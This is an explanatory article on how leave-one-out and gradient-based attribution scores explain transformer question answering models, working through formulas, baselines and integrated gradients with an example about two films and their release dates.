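# Leave-one-out versus gradient explanations of transformer question answering models: which is more faithful?

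## What does it mean to explain an answer by scoring the input?

A question answering model takes a question, usually with a relevant text, and returns an answer. Almost all such models today are transformers, neural networks that turn a text into a sequence of vectors and update each vector many times by mixing in information from the others, an operation called attention. The network contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from them why it gave one answer rather than another. Attribution methods partially remedy this by giving each part of the input a score, meant to express how much that part mattered to the output.

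*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes two popular families of such methods. Removal-based methods, of which leave-one-out is the simplest, delete or replace part of the input, run the model again and measure how much its output changes. Gradient-based methods compute a derivative, which is how fast the output would change if the numbers representing part of the input changed slightly.

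Leave-one-out and gradient methods can give different scores for the same answer from the same model. We can only judge which is right once we know what the scores are meant to measure.

### From text to answer

Before a transformer processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words (one version of the BERT model receives the surname Brabin as "bra" and "bin"). The model then converts each token into an embedding, a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers learned in training. For every candidate output, the model computes a logit, a raw score that can be positive or negative. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A candidate's log-probability is the logarithm of its probability, which is zero if the candidate is certain and more negative the less likely it is.

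What counts as a candidate depends on the kind of model. An extractive model answers by marking out a stretch of the text in front of it. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, gave what became the standard recipe. Question and passage go into the model as one sequence, and the model produces a final vector T_i for every token i. Training for the task adds just two more vectors, S for starts and E for ends. The probability that the answer starts at token i is

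P_i = exp(S · T_i) / Σ_j exp(S · T_j)

so that S · T_i is the start logit and the fraction is the softmax. The same formula with E in place of S covers the end. A candidate answer from token i to token j scores S · T_i + E · T_j, and the model returns the highest-scoring candidate whose end does not come before its start.

A generative model produces its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one and adds it to the sequence. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) therefore writes the probability of a whole answer as the probability of the first token given the text and the question, times the probability of the second token given the text, the question and the first token, and so on. The log-probability of the answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. An answer whose three tokens have probabilities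 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36 and a log-probability of about −1.02.

The models also differ in which tokens can influence each other, which affects attribution. In BERT, every token can use information from every other token, so the vectors for the passage already reflect the question. In a left-to-right model, the usual design for generation, a token can use information only from earlier tokens. If the passage comes before the question, the model computes the passage's vectors without any influence from the question and matches the two only later in the sequence.

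### Two films and two dates

Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022) give a short example in *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*. The question is "Which film came out earlier, Blind Shaft or The Mask of Fu Manchu?" The text has two sentences. The first describes Blind Shaft as a 2003 film about con artists in the illegal coal mines of northern China. The second describes The Mask of Fu Manchu as a 1932 adventure film directed by Charles Brabin. The answer is The Mask of Fu Manchu.

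A careful reader would use "came out", which shows that the question is about release dates, and "earlier", which shows that the answer is the title with the smaller year. The reader would then find both titles in the text and compare the years beside them, 1932 and 2003. The reader doesn't need the details about con artists, coal mines and Charles Brabin.

Comparing a model with this reader requires choosing a source and a target score in advance. The source is the unit that receives a score, which can be a token, a sentence or a whole passage. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly use sentences, which would give the text in this example only two scores. The target score is the single number that the attribution explains.

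The choice of target score can affect the explanation. For an extractive model, Ray Choudhury and colleagues explain only the start of the answer, here the token "The" that opens the second sentence. In a check of one removal method on 100 comparison questions, they found that averaging the start and end scores ranked the tokens very similarly. For generative models, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, use the logit of the first answer token. That is sensible for an answer like "Ankara" but less suitable for "The Mask of Fu Manchu", because "The" might also begin a different answer, such as "The earlier film was Blind Shaft". Cohen-Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by using the probability of the entire answer, or of any statement within it.

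Logits and log-probabilities also come apart. If z_i is the logit of candidate i, then

log p_i = z_i − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

and the second term contains every rival candidate. Suppose that the token "2003" does its work by pushing down the logit of Blind Shaft and leaves the logit of The Mask of Fu Manchu alone. An attribution of the winner's logit will give "2003" nothing. An attribution of its log-probability will give "2003" a good deal. Neither is mistaken, because they explain different numbers. Two methods are only in competition when they share a target score.

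### Plausible and false

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of an explanation that researchers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output.

An explanation can easily look right to a reader without describing how the model reached its answer. For example, a model might learn a crude rule in training, which is to return whichever film is named second when a question contains the word "earlier". Asked about the two films, it returns The Mask of Fu Manchu, which is correct. A heat-map, which is a copy of the input with the high-scoring tokens in colour, then highlights "earlier", "2003" and "1932". A careful reader would have marked the same tokens, but the heat-map is wrong about this model, because the dates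 played no part and swapping them would not change the answer.

The habit is made up, but real models do depend on particular words. Ray Choudhury and colleagues tested five models. The smallest, BERT-small, gave exactly the right answer to 87% of comparison questions containing "earlier", "first" or "older", the words that dominated its training data, but to only 28% of the rest. A model that had learned to compare dates should not show a gap of that size. When the researchers replaced comparison words with their opposites, such as "earlier" with "later", so that the right answer changed, BERT-small's score for overlap with the right answer fell from 68.2 to 45.3. The score of the largest model, RoBERTa-large, fell only from 99.4 to 98.9. Both models gave plenty of right answers, and a heat-map highlighting the dates would look equally convincing for either.

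In *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021) describe a RoBERTa model that correctly answered "yes" when asked whether two films were both documentaries. Integrated gradients (a gradient-based method) and DiffMask (which learns which tokens it can hide without changing the answer) both gave high scores to the two occurrences of "documentary" in the text. The model still answered "yes" when Ye and colleagues changed one or both of these words to "romance", even though the high scores suggest that it had compared them.

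This is good evidence against the natural conclusion, but weaker evidence against the scores themselves. Perhaps "documentary" did raise the logit of "yes", but never by enough to decide the answer. In that case the scores were accurate about the logit, and the user was wrong to read them as a statement about the answer. Ye and colleagues would reply that people do read highlights this way, and that an explanation ought to support that reading. That is a reasonable demand, but a stronger one than accuracy about the logit.

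Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this distinction that human judgement of an explanation's quality should not be used to test faithfulness. If people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. They judge plausibility instead, and mistaking that for faithfulness can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but unfaithful explanation.

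The rule also applies to explanations that look odd. Ray Choudhury and colleagues print the integrated-gradients scores for the question about the two films and remark that such scores need not match a human rationale. A mismatch doesn't count against the method, because a faithful explanation will look odd if the model used odd words.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so for any method someone can find an input on which it fails. They suspect that strict faithfulness is a "unicorn". We therefore learn little by calling a method unfaithful, and it is more useful to ask which method is more faithful, for which models and on which inputs.

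### Causing an answer and supporting it

The sentence about The Mask of Fu Manchu supports the answer because readers can check the 1932 date there, but it may not have caused the model to give that answer. The release dates of both films may have been in a large generative model's training data, and the model might give the same answer with the text deleted.

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, named the two relations corroborative and contributive. A corroborative source supports a statement, whichever model produced it. A contributive source is one whose absence would have changed what this model wrote. Worledge and colleagues had training documents in mind for the second relation, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues extended it to the text in a model's context. In their example, a model misreads a fact in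 that text and writes something untrue. A search for support may find nothing, because nothing in the text supports the statement, but a search for causes should still find the sentence that the model misread.

Leave-one-out and gradient scores are both meant to capture the contributive relation, meaning which parts of the input influenced the answer. The citations that many commercial systems print beside their answers are usually evaluated for the corroborative relation, meaning whether the source supports the answer. A citation can pass that test even if the source did not influence the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization. For example, a model produces "Berlin" as the capital of Germany from memory, then finds a document that agrees.

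To look for it, they took Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built to cite its sources, and collected short statements from its answers to real people's questions. They inserted each statement, typically two to four tokens long, into a different document that did not otherwise support it, then ran the question again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when the model had previously judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

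Judging by these numbers, the model often seems to cite by matching words. This does not prove that it answered from memory, because inserting text into a document may also change how the model uses that document. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they assume it does not, and that testing only one model limits the scope of their study. They define a faithful citation as one that both supports the statement and causally affected it. By this definition, a sentence the model misread can never be a faithful citation, although an attribution method that gives it a high score for influencing the answer is faithful to the model.

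### Why question answering is a hard case

Much of the early work on attribution for text dealt with tasks such as deciding whether a film review is favourable. In these tasks, a single word such as "wonderful" can count in favour more or less wherever it appears, so a list of words with scores is a natural way to explain the decision.

Ye and colleagues argue that question answering is different because it depends on a correspondence between the question and the text. The token "1932" makes The Mask of Fu Manchu the right answer only because the other date is 2003 and the question contains "earlier". If 2003 were changed to 1925, or "earlier" to "later", the same token in the same place would make The Mask of Fu Manchu the wrong answer. A high score for "1932" is compatible with both a model that compared the two years and one that returns whatever title is next to an old-looking date.

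Jacovi and Goldberg point out that heat-maps rely on the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. A comparison of two dates violates this assumption. One response is to score pairs of tokens, so that "earlier" with "1932" gets its own score. Ye and colleagues found that pairwise scores predicted the behaviour of their RoBERTa models better than single-token scores did, although the best pairwise method was their own. Pairwise scores are also harder to inspect, since an input of sixty tokens has 3,600 ordered pairs.

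Another response is to use larger sources, such as whole sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did this with Llama-3-8B, a generative model from 2024, and found that adding up the sentences' individual scores often predicted quite well what happened when they removed several sentences together. The sentence about The Mask of Fu Manchu contains both the title and its date, so that match no longer has to be split between tokens. But the comparison with 2003, which the question asks for, still spans two sentences.

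## How is a leave-one-out score computed, and what does it measure?

A leave-one-out score measures how much a target score drops when one source is removed from the input. The model first answers the question using the whole input. We choose a target score, such as the log-probability of that answer, and record its value. Then we remove one source, give the model the altered input followed by the same answer, and record the target score again without having the model write a new answer. The removed source's score is the first value minus the second. To score the next source, we put this one back and repeat.

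Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write the score of a source s as

LOO(s) = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without s)

where R is the model's response, Q the question and C the text. The same subtraction works for a word in the question. For an extractive model, the start logit can take the place of the log-probability.

To use invented numbers for the question about the two films, a generative model might give the answer "The Mask of Fu Manchu" a probability of 0.90 with the full text. Without "1932" the probability is 0.45, so the score of "1932" is log 0.90 − log 0.45, or 0.69. With "1932" restored and "earlier" removed from the question, the probability is 0.60, so "earlier" scores 0.41.

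A difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so a score of 0.69 means that the removal halved the probability. A fall from 0.90 to 0.45 and a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 both give this score. Some researchers subtract the plain probabilities instead, which gives 0.45 for the first fall and 0.01 for the second.

Neither version measures whether removing a word would change the model's answer. If The Mask of Fu Manchu falls to a probability of 0.60 without "earlier", it is still the most probable answer, so the model would probably return it. If it falls to 0.45, Blind Shaft may have overtaken it, or the lost probability may be spread across a dozen other strings.

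Scores can also be negative. If removing a distracting phrase raised the probability from 0.90 to 0.95, the phrase would score −0.05. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) sets negative scores to zero and turns the rest into shares of a total. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) drops the sign, on the grounds that a change in either direction shows that the response depends on the word. Setting negative scores to zero suits finding what pushed the model towards its answer. Dropping the sign finds influence in either direction, but it can rank a word that worked against the answer highest.

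### What goes in the gap

There are several ways to remove a word, and they can give different scores. The simplest is to delete it and close the gap. This works well for "1932", since "The Mask of Fu Manchu is a pre-Code adventure film" is still a grammatical sentence. But every later token shifts by one position, and transformers are sensitive to position, so part of the change in the target score may come from the shift. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by keeping every token in its original position and preventing the other tokens from drawing any information from the removed one.

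Occlusion replaces a token with a neutral one instead of deleting it. Ray Choudhury and colleagues replaced each token in turn with the mask token and measured the change in the start score. This is practical for extractive models, whose answers must be spans of the text, because masking a token keeps its position and therefore its start logit. Deleting the "The" that opens an answer would remove the very logit we meant to measure. However, the mask token may not be neutral. BERT is pretrained largely to predict the tokens that masks hide, so it may still treat a masked "1932" as some year.

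Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, object to deleting words or replacing them with neutral tokens because both often produce ungrammatical sentences. In their example, a model that judges whether a review is favourable treats ungrammatical text as unfavourable. Deleting the last word of "It's a masterpiece" flips its judgement, but deleting an irrelevant word might flip it just as easily, because the model is reacting to the grammar.

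Their remedy is to have a language model propose likely words for the gap and to average over them. If f is the probability of the output being explained, they estimate its value without word i as

f(x without i) ≈ Σ_w p(w | x without i) · f(x with w in place of i)

where p is the probability that the language model gives to word w in that gap. The score is f(x) minus this average.

One of their examples is the phrase "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", which a RoBERTa model correctly classified as negative. Deleting "forced" made little difference, since the other words are negative enough without it. Yet "forced" scored highly under resampling, which measures the effect of replacing a word rather than removing it. Some of the proposed replacements, such as "cold" and "old", left the phrase negative, but with "warm", "nice" or "beautiful" the probability of a negative classification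 fell below 0.1%.

In our example, "pre-Code" refers to Hollywood films made before the industry began to enforce its censorship code in 1934. A good language model would fill the gap in "a … pre-Code adventure film" with years around 1930, well before 2003. The answer would hardly change, so "1932" would score close to zero even in a model that reads the date and compares it with the other one. Resampling measures what a word adds to what its surroundings already imply, which is useful to know but different from what the model used.

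Harbecke and Alt compared the scores from resampling and deletion on three classification tasks, using RoBERTa models. The average correlation was 0.60 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 for judging reviews and only 0.25 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical, where deleting a word can easily change the right label. Replacing words with a token for unknown words, instead of deleting them, gave slightly lower correlations. Two removal-based explanations of the same decision could therefore rank the words quite differently. Harbecke and Alt didn't test which ranking is more faithful, and their experiment didn't include question answering.

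### Larger sources and broken questions

The score also depends on the size of the source. A model can often make up for a single missing token. If "Manchu" is removed, for example, "The Mask of Fu" is still easy to match with the title in the question. Removing the whole sentence takes away both the title and the date, so it usually produces a larger drop.

The choice between removing sentences and removing paragraphs may matter less. Liu and colleagues computed leave-one-out scores for Llama 3.1 70B, a generative model from 2024, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. A paragraph's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores. This is encouraging, but we should expect roughly this result if most sentences score near zero and one decisive sentence produces the paragraph's effect. It is weak evidence about whether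 the scores of single tokens add up to the score of a sentence.

Removing a word from the question can also leave it with no right answer. Without "earlier", our question reads "Which film came out, Blind Shaft or The Mask of Fu Manchu?", and both did. The 0.60 therefore partly reflects what the model does with a question that makes no sense. If it defaults to the second title, "earlier" will get a low score even if the model normally uses the word correctly.

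Ray Choudhury and colleagues count removing question words among the edits that people cannot interpret, so they replaced "earlier" with "later" in their own tests. Suppose this swap lowered the probability of The Mask of Fu Manchu to 0.05 (again an invented number). "Earlier" would then score 2.89, about seven times its score under deletion, because the same model's answer to the original question is being compared with its answer to a different alternative.

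### One number for a whole answer

The leave-one-out score of a whole answer is a sum over its tokens, like the log-probability. In our example, most of the 0.69 would probably come from the first token or two, because once the model has written "The Mask", few continuations of the title are likely.

For longer responses, researchers often divide the sum by the number of tokens. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* takes this average over the whole response, and *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) takes it over each sentence. Averaging makes responses of different lengths comparable without changing how the sources rank for a given response. But it also dilutes large drops on single tokens. In a sentence of twelve tokens, a drop of 0.69 on the only token that matters becomes an average drop of about 0.06.

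*Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* also uses a target that includes more than the answer's tokens. At each step it compares the model's probabilities for the entire vocabulary with and without the source, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. This measure can rise even when the answer's own probability stays the same, because removing the source can shift probability among the other tokens. Like an unsigned score, it doesn't show whether the change helped the answer.

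### If this alone were missing

Once we have made these choices, a leave-one-out score measures exactly how much the target score changes when one source is removed and everything else is kept. But people who ask how much a source mattered often want to know something else.

If the text gave the 1932 date twice, for instance, removing either mention alone might barely change the model's output, and both would then score close to zero. We also can't tell from a score of 0.69 for "1932" whether the model compared the two years.

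The score also doesn't reliably show whether an answer came from the retrieved passages or the model's memory. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a value in the passages with a false one and asked the question again. They counted the claim as coming from memory if the model still gave the original value, and from the passages if it gave the false one. They then tested whether leave-one-out scores could distinguish the two kinds of claim in six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Given one claim of each kind, the scores would rank them correctly 54% to 67% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

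Abbas and colleagues suggest that deletion measures something other than what they wanted to know. Removing a passage withdraws support from every candidate value at once, so it does not force the model to choose between them. The model may also be able to produce the same value from another passage or from memory, and then the drop is small whichever source it originally used. I think this is right, but it is an objection to how the scores are used, not to their accuracy.

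### The cost of removal

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. Leave-one-out requires one forward pass for the full input and another for each source. Our example has about sixty tokens, so scoring each of them takes about 61 passes, while scoring the two sentences of the text takes three. A simple gradient method needs one forward pass and one backward pass, regardless of the number of sources. The backward pass works from the output back to the input and typically takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass.

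The gap is a serious problem only for long texts. Liu and colleagues point out that scoring every source in a long text can take orders of magnitude more computation than generating the answer. In left-to-right models, removing a sentence doesn't change the vectors for the tokens before it, so a program can store those vectors and reuse them. This saves about half of the computation in theory, and in practice it made scoring about 1.6 times as fast. It doesn't help with BERT, which isn't a left-to-right model.

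Liaw and colleagues ask how much cheaper leave-one-out could become if we accepted approximate scores with a guarantee. They give each of n sources a weight between 0 (fully present) and 1 (removed), which gradually fades the source out of the attention calculations. The target score is then a smooth function φ of the n weights, and leave-one-out needs its value at the n points where one weight is 1 and the others are 0. Around the full input, φ has a Taylor expansion:

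φ(w) = φ(0) + first-order terms + second-order terms + …

The first-order terms are the derivatives of the target score with respect to the weights, and a backward pass computes them exactly. The higher-order terms correct for curvature and for interactions between sources. Order r has n^r coefficients, too many to compute one by one, so the algorithm estimates what it needs from derivatives in random directions, which Liaw and colleagues call sketches. It then tests the few sources whose estimates look least reliable by actually removing them.

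The guarantee depends on an assumption called stability. Write ‖T_r‖ for the overall size of the coefficients of order r (the square root of the sum of their squares). A function φ is stable if there is a bound α(B) such that

‖T_r‖ ≤ α(B) / B^r for every B > 0 and every r ≥ 1

What the proof needs is that α(4) is finite, so that the limit on the size of the coefficients shrinks by a factor of four with each order. Interactions among many sources must, in other words, fade quickly. If they do, then with probability at least 1 − δ every estimated value is within ε · α(4) of the true one, and the number of calls to the model is at most of the order of

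(√log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε

or n, if that is smaller. The length of the text has dropped out. Liaw and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed chance of failure, no algorithm restricted to the same kind of query can do better by more than a constant factor. This lower bound does not cover algorithms that exploit the internal structure of the network.

The theorem is remarkable, but it should not yet be expected to make scores quick to compute. The constants in the proof are large. With ε at one-sixteenth and a 99% chance of success, they give about 19,500 calls, so the method is guaranteed to need fewer calls only on inputs with more sources than that. Constants in proofs are usually pessimistic, and the method may do much better in practice. However, each call takes more computation than an ordinary pass because it also has to carry higher derivatives.

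There is also little evidence that real models are stable. Liaw and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, on one question with twelve short passages. Only the seventh contained the answer. They identified that passage by its large derivative, scored it by removing it, and left it out of the sketches. For the other eleven, the estimated size of the coefficients fell steadily from the first order to the fourth. This is consistent with stability, but those eleven passages were irrelevant to the question, and interactions seem most likely among relevant passages. Liaw and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept and note that with twelve passages it may be quicker to remove each one in turn.

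### Removal without access to the model

The sketching algorithm needs derivatives, and so it needs the network's weights. Ordinary leave-one-out needs neither, so anyone who can send a model an altered input and read the probability of a fixed answer can compute it. Abbas and colleagues note that closed frontier models do not expose the required probabilities, so even ordinary leave-one-out can't be computed for many commercial models.

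Fragkathoulas and Chlapanis (2024), in *Local Explanations and Self-Explanations for Assessing Faithfulness in black-box LLMs*, used only the models' text output. Instead of using a log-probability, they checked whether the model's new answer was still correct. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on Natural Questions, which pairs real users' questions with extracts from Wikipedia. To limit the influence of memory, they kept only the 311 questions, out of 790, that GPT-4o got wrong without the extract.

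They cut the extract into three parts and gave the model each part alone. If a part was enough for a correct answer, they divided that part into five groups of words and replaced each group in turn with an underscore. If replacing a group made the answer wrong, they counted that group as necessary. By their count, this takes 16 calls per question regardless of the extract's length, although the three calls that test the parts seem to bring the maximum to 19.

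The procedure found necessary words for 100 of the 224 questions that GPT-3.5 answered correctly with the full extract, and for 149 of the 227 that GPT-4o answered correctly. Some of the failures come from the first stage, because an answer may need facts from two different parts of the extract. Others probably come from the crude target score, because a fall from 0.90 to 0.60, like the one for "earlier" in our example, would usually leave the answer correct and so count as no effect.

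## How is a gradient score computed, and what does it measure?

A gradient score measures how quickly the target score would change if a token's embedding changed slightly. It is computed from the slope of the target score at the original input, whereas leave-one-out compares the target score on two different inputs.

Write e for a token's embedding and g for its gradient, the vector of derivatives of the target score with respect to each number in e. If we add a small vector d to the embedding, the target score changes by approximately

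g · d = g_1 d_1 + g_2 d_2 + …

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose "1932", in the question about the two films, has the embedding (0.5, −1.0) and the gradient (0.8, 0.2). Raising the first number from 0.50 to 0.51 would raise the target score by about 0.008, and raising the second by 0.01 would raise the score by about 0.002.

The approximation is reliable only for small changes. The slope may be different further away, and it may be close to zero at the real input even though the token matters, a problem known as saturation. Also, no word has the embedding (0.51, −1.0), so a gradient describes how the model would respond to an input that nobody could type.

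### From a vector to one number

A heat-map needs one number per token, so we have to reduce g to a single score. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, remark that papers rarely discuss this step. There are three common ways to do it:

- The L1 norm adds up the absolute values, which gives 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0.
- The L2 norm is the length of the vector, √(0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.82.
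- Gradient times input is the dot product of the gradient with the embedding, 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−1.0) = 0.20.

The L2 norm of the gradient is the fastest rate at which the target score can rise when the embedding moves a short distance in any direction. Moving in the opposite direction lowers the score just as fast, so the norm can't distinguish support from opposition. If the gradient were (−0.8, −0.2), the norm would still be 0.82.

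Gradient times input estimates how far the target score would fall if the token's embedding shrank in a straight line to the zero vector, assuming the slope stayed constant. With the reversed gradient, gradient times input would be −0.20, meaning that the token counts against the answer.

We can also compare "1932" with the mask token instead of the zero vector. If the mask token has the embedding (0.1, 0.3), subtracting it from the embedding of "1932" leaves (0.4, −1.3). The dot product with the gradient is then 0.32 − 0.26 = 0.06. This estimates how much the target score would fall if the mask token replaced "1932", and it is less than a third of the gradient score from the zero vector comparison.

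These choices can also reorder the tokens. The table adds invented values for two more words from the example.

| Token | Embedding | Gradient | L2 norm | Gradient times input | The same, after subtracting the mask embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1932" | (0.5, −1.0) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| "2003" | (−0.9, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.1) | 0.61 | −0.50 | −0.59 |
| "earlier" | (1.0, −0.5) | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

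The norm puts "1932" first and "earlier" last. Gradient times input puts "earlier" first and "2003" last, with a negative score.

The same thing happens in real models. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film review that a BERT model classified as positive or negative. The token "eastwood" had the highest L2 norm in the review and the lowest gradient times input. A developer checking whether the model relied on actors' names could not tell from these two scores.

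Bastings and colleagues tested which scores to trust by planting made-up tokens in the training data of BERT classifiers, so that these tokens alone determined the label of some examples. They then measured what share of the highest-scoring tokens were planted. Across nine combinations of dataset and planted rule, the share was between 87% and 100% for the L1 and L2 norms, and between 29% and 59% for gradient times input. It was less than half for the plain average of the numbers in the gradient, which some earlier researchers had used, perhaps because positive and negative numbers cancel.

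This is strong evidence for the norm in these models, but it comes from classification, not question answering. It also doesn't test whether a method can distinguish tokens that support a prediction from tokens that oppose it. In the simplest version of the experiment, the planted token always favoured the label the model predicted, so lacking a sign didn't hurt the norm's results. In LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time, gradient times input usually did better than the norm.

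Madsen and colleagues tested signed and unsigned scores on RoBERTa models they had trained to handle masked tokens. They masked the highest-scoring tokens first and measured how quickly performance fell. On their scale, 0 is the result for a random order, and 100 means that performance fell immediately to its level with every token masked. On film reviews, gradient times input scored −12 with its sign and 24 without it, so the signed version did worse than a random order. The L1 and L2 norms both scored 40. On bAbI-2, a set of artificial stories with questions, gradient times input scored 66 with its sign and 92 without it, and both norms scored 96.

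Dropping the sign from a gradient score may give a better ranking of tokens, even though it discards information. If the signs are often wrong, sorting by the signed score puts important tokens at the bottom of the list, while sorting by magnitude keeps them near the top.

Even "gradient norm" can refer to two different numbers. Madsen and colleagues take the gradient with respect to a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, 1 for the token that is present and 0 for the rest. By the chain rule, the gradient's entry for a vocabulary token v is g · e_v, where e_v is that token's embedding. Multiplying this gradient by the input still gives g · e. But its norm combines the dot products for the whole vocabulary, so it can rank the input tokens differently from the norm of g.

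### Averaging along a path

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at one point with the average slope along a path. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information, and move in a straight line to the real input. If F is the target score, x the real input and b the baseline, the score of token t is

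IG_t = (x_t − b_t) · ∫₀¹ ∇_t F(b + α(x − b)) dα

Here x_t and b_t are the token's embeddings in the real and baseline inputs, and ∇_t F is the gradient of F with respect to that token's embedding. As α rises from 0 to 1, all the token embeddings move together from their baseline values to their real ones.

A computer approximates the integral by taking the gradient at m evenly spaced points and averaging:

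IG_t ≈ (x_t − b_t) · (1/m) Σ_k ∇_t F(b + (k/m)(x − b)), for k = 1, …, m

Suppose we use the mask token as the baseline for "1932" and take four steps. The gradients at the four points are (0.2, −0.6), (0.6, −0.8), (0.8, −0.4) and (0.8, 0.2), the last of which is the gradient at the real input. Their average is (0.6, −0.4). The difference between the embeddings is (0.4, −1.3), as before, so the score is 0.24 + 0.52 = 0.76, whereas using the last gradient alone gave 0.06.

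The appeal of the method is that the scores add up to something definite. If the integral is exact,

Σ_t IG_t = F(x) − F(b)

This property is called completeness. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* derives it from the fundamental theorem of calculus, by which adding up the slope along a path gives the total change between its ends. Suppose The Mask of Fu Manchu has a probability of 0.90 with the real input and 0.001 with the baseline. The scores for its log-probability must then add up to log 0.90 − log 0.001, or 6.80, and a token that scores 1.70 accounts for a quarter of the rise. A gradient norm of 0.82 can't be read as a share in this way. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning.

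Completeness also lets us check the arithmetic. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct total, and they advise using more steps if the error is larger. For a translation model, they needed 100 to 1,000 steps. Each step takes a forward and a backward pass, so integrated gradients with 300 steps would take more computation than leave-one-out on our sixty-token example.

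Scores that add up to the correct total may still not divide it sensibly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The first number is the smaller one all along the straight path from baseline to input, so integrated gradients gives it the entire score of 1 and gives the second number 0. If we instead changed the numbers from their baseline values to their input values one at a time, and averaged over both orders, each would get one half. Both divisions add up to 1, and they concede that preferring one of them is somewhat subjective.

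"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" argues for the straight line because, among methods that follow a single path, only the straight-line method always gives equal scores to two inputs that play identical roles and have identical values. That is a good reason to prefer it to a curved path, but it doesn't establish how to divide credit between two dates that the model has to compare.

### Choosing a baseline

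Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives a target score near zero. For an object recognition model, a black image meets both conditions. For text, they replace every embedding with a zero vector, although they admit that this is not a valid input. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so the zero vector represents complete unimportance.

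Other researchers use real tokens. Ye and colleagues describe the mask token and the padding token as the typical choices. The padding token fills unused positions when a program processes texts of different lengths together. Both tokens at least have embeddings in the model's vocabulary, though neither is necessarily neutral.

The choice of baseline matters a great deal. Bastings and colleagues tested all three on BERT in their planted-token experiment. In short film reviews, the zero baseline found 29% of single planted tokens, the mask baseline 71% and the padding baseline 79%. In reviews about ten times as long, the figures were 59%, 99% and 28%, so padding went from best to worst. These results come from a single training run, so small differences may not mean much, but these are large. Overall, none of the baselines did as well as the L2 norm of the plain gradient.

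With the zero baseline, integrated gradients gave exactly the same percentages as gradient times input, whether it used 100 steps or 1,000. This may be because BERT rescales each token's vector to a standard size immediately after the embedding layer. Shrinking an embedding towards zero would then change little about the rest of the network's input until the embedding was almost zero, so the extra steps would add almost no information.

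We also have to decide which tokens the baseline replaces. In their translation example, Sundararajan and colleagues kept the markers for the start and end of the input. In question answering, we could similarly keep the question and replace only the text. The scores would then divide up what the text adds when the model already has the question. If we replace the question as well, "earlier" gets a score, but the comparison is with an input that contains no question.

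Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that every attribution method makes assumptions. They ask researchers to report the baseline and the path along with the scores. This seems a minimal requirement, since without the baseline we don't know what total the scores add up to.

### Points that are not words

There is usually no word whose embedding lies halfway between that of "1932" and that of the mask token. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, object that integrated gradients therefore averages slopes at points unlike any input the model was trained on, where its behaviour may be arbitrary.

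To fix this, they use a crooked path that stays closer to real words. Their algorithm picks the next word from the current word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary, then adjusts its embedding so that every number lies between the corresponding values in the input word's embedding and the baseline. It repeats this until it has enough points. The scores still add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline.

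Sanyal and Ren compared the two methods on three models and three sets of film reviews. They removed the 20% of words with the highest scores, or kept only those words, and measured the effect on the prediction. By their count, the new path did better in eight of the nine settings. The improvement is real, but staying close to real words may not explain it. The exception was RoBERTa on long reviews, where the new path was also much closer to real words (an average distance of about 0.48, compared with 0.71) but its scores did worse.

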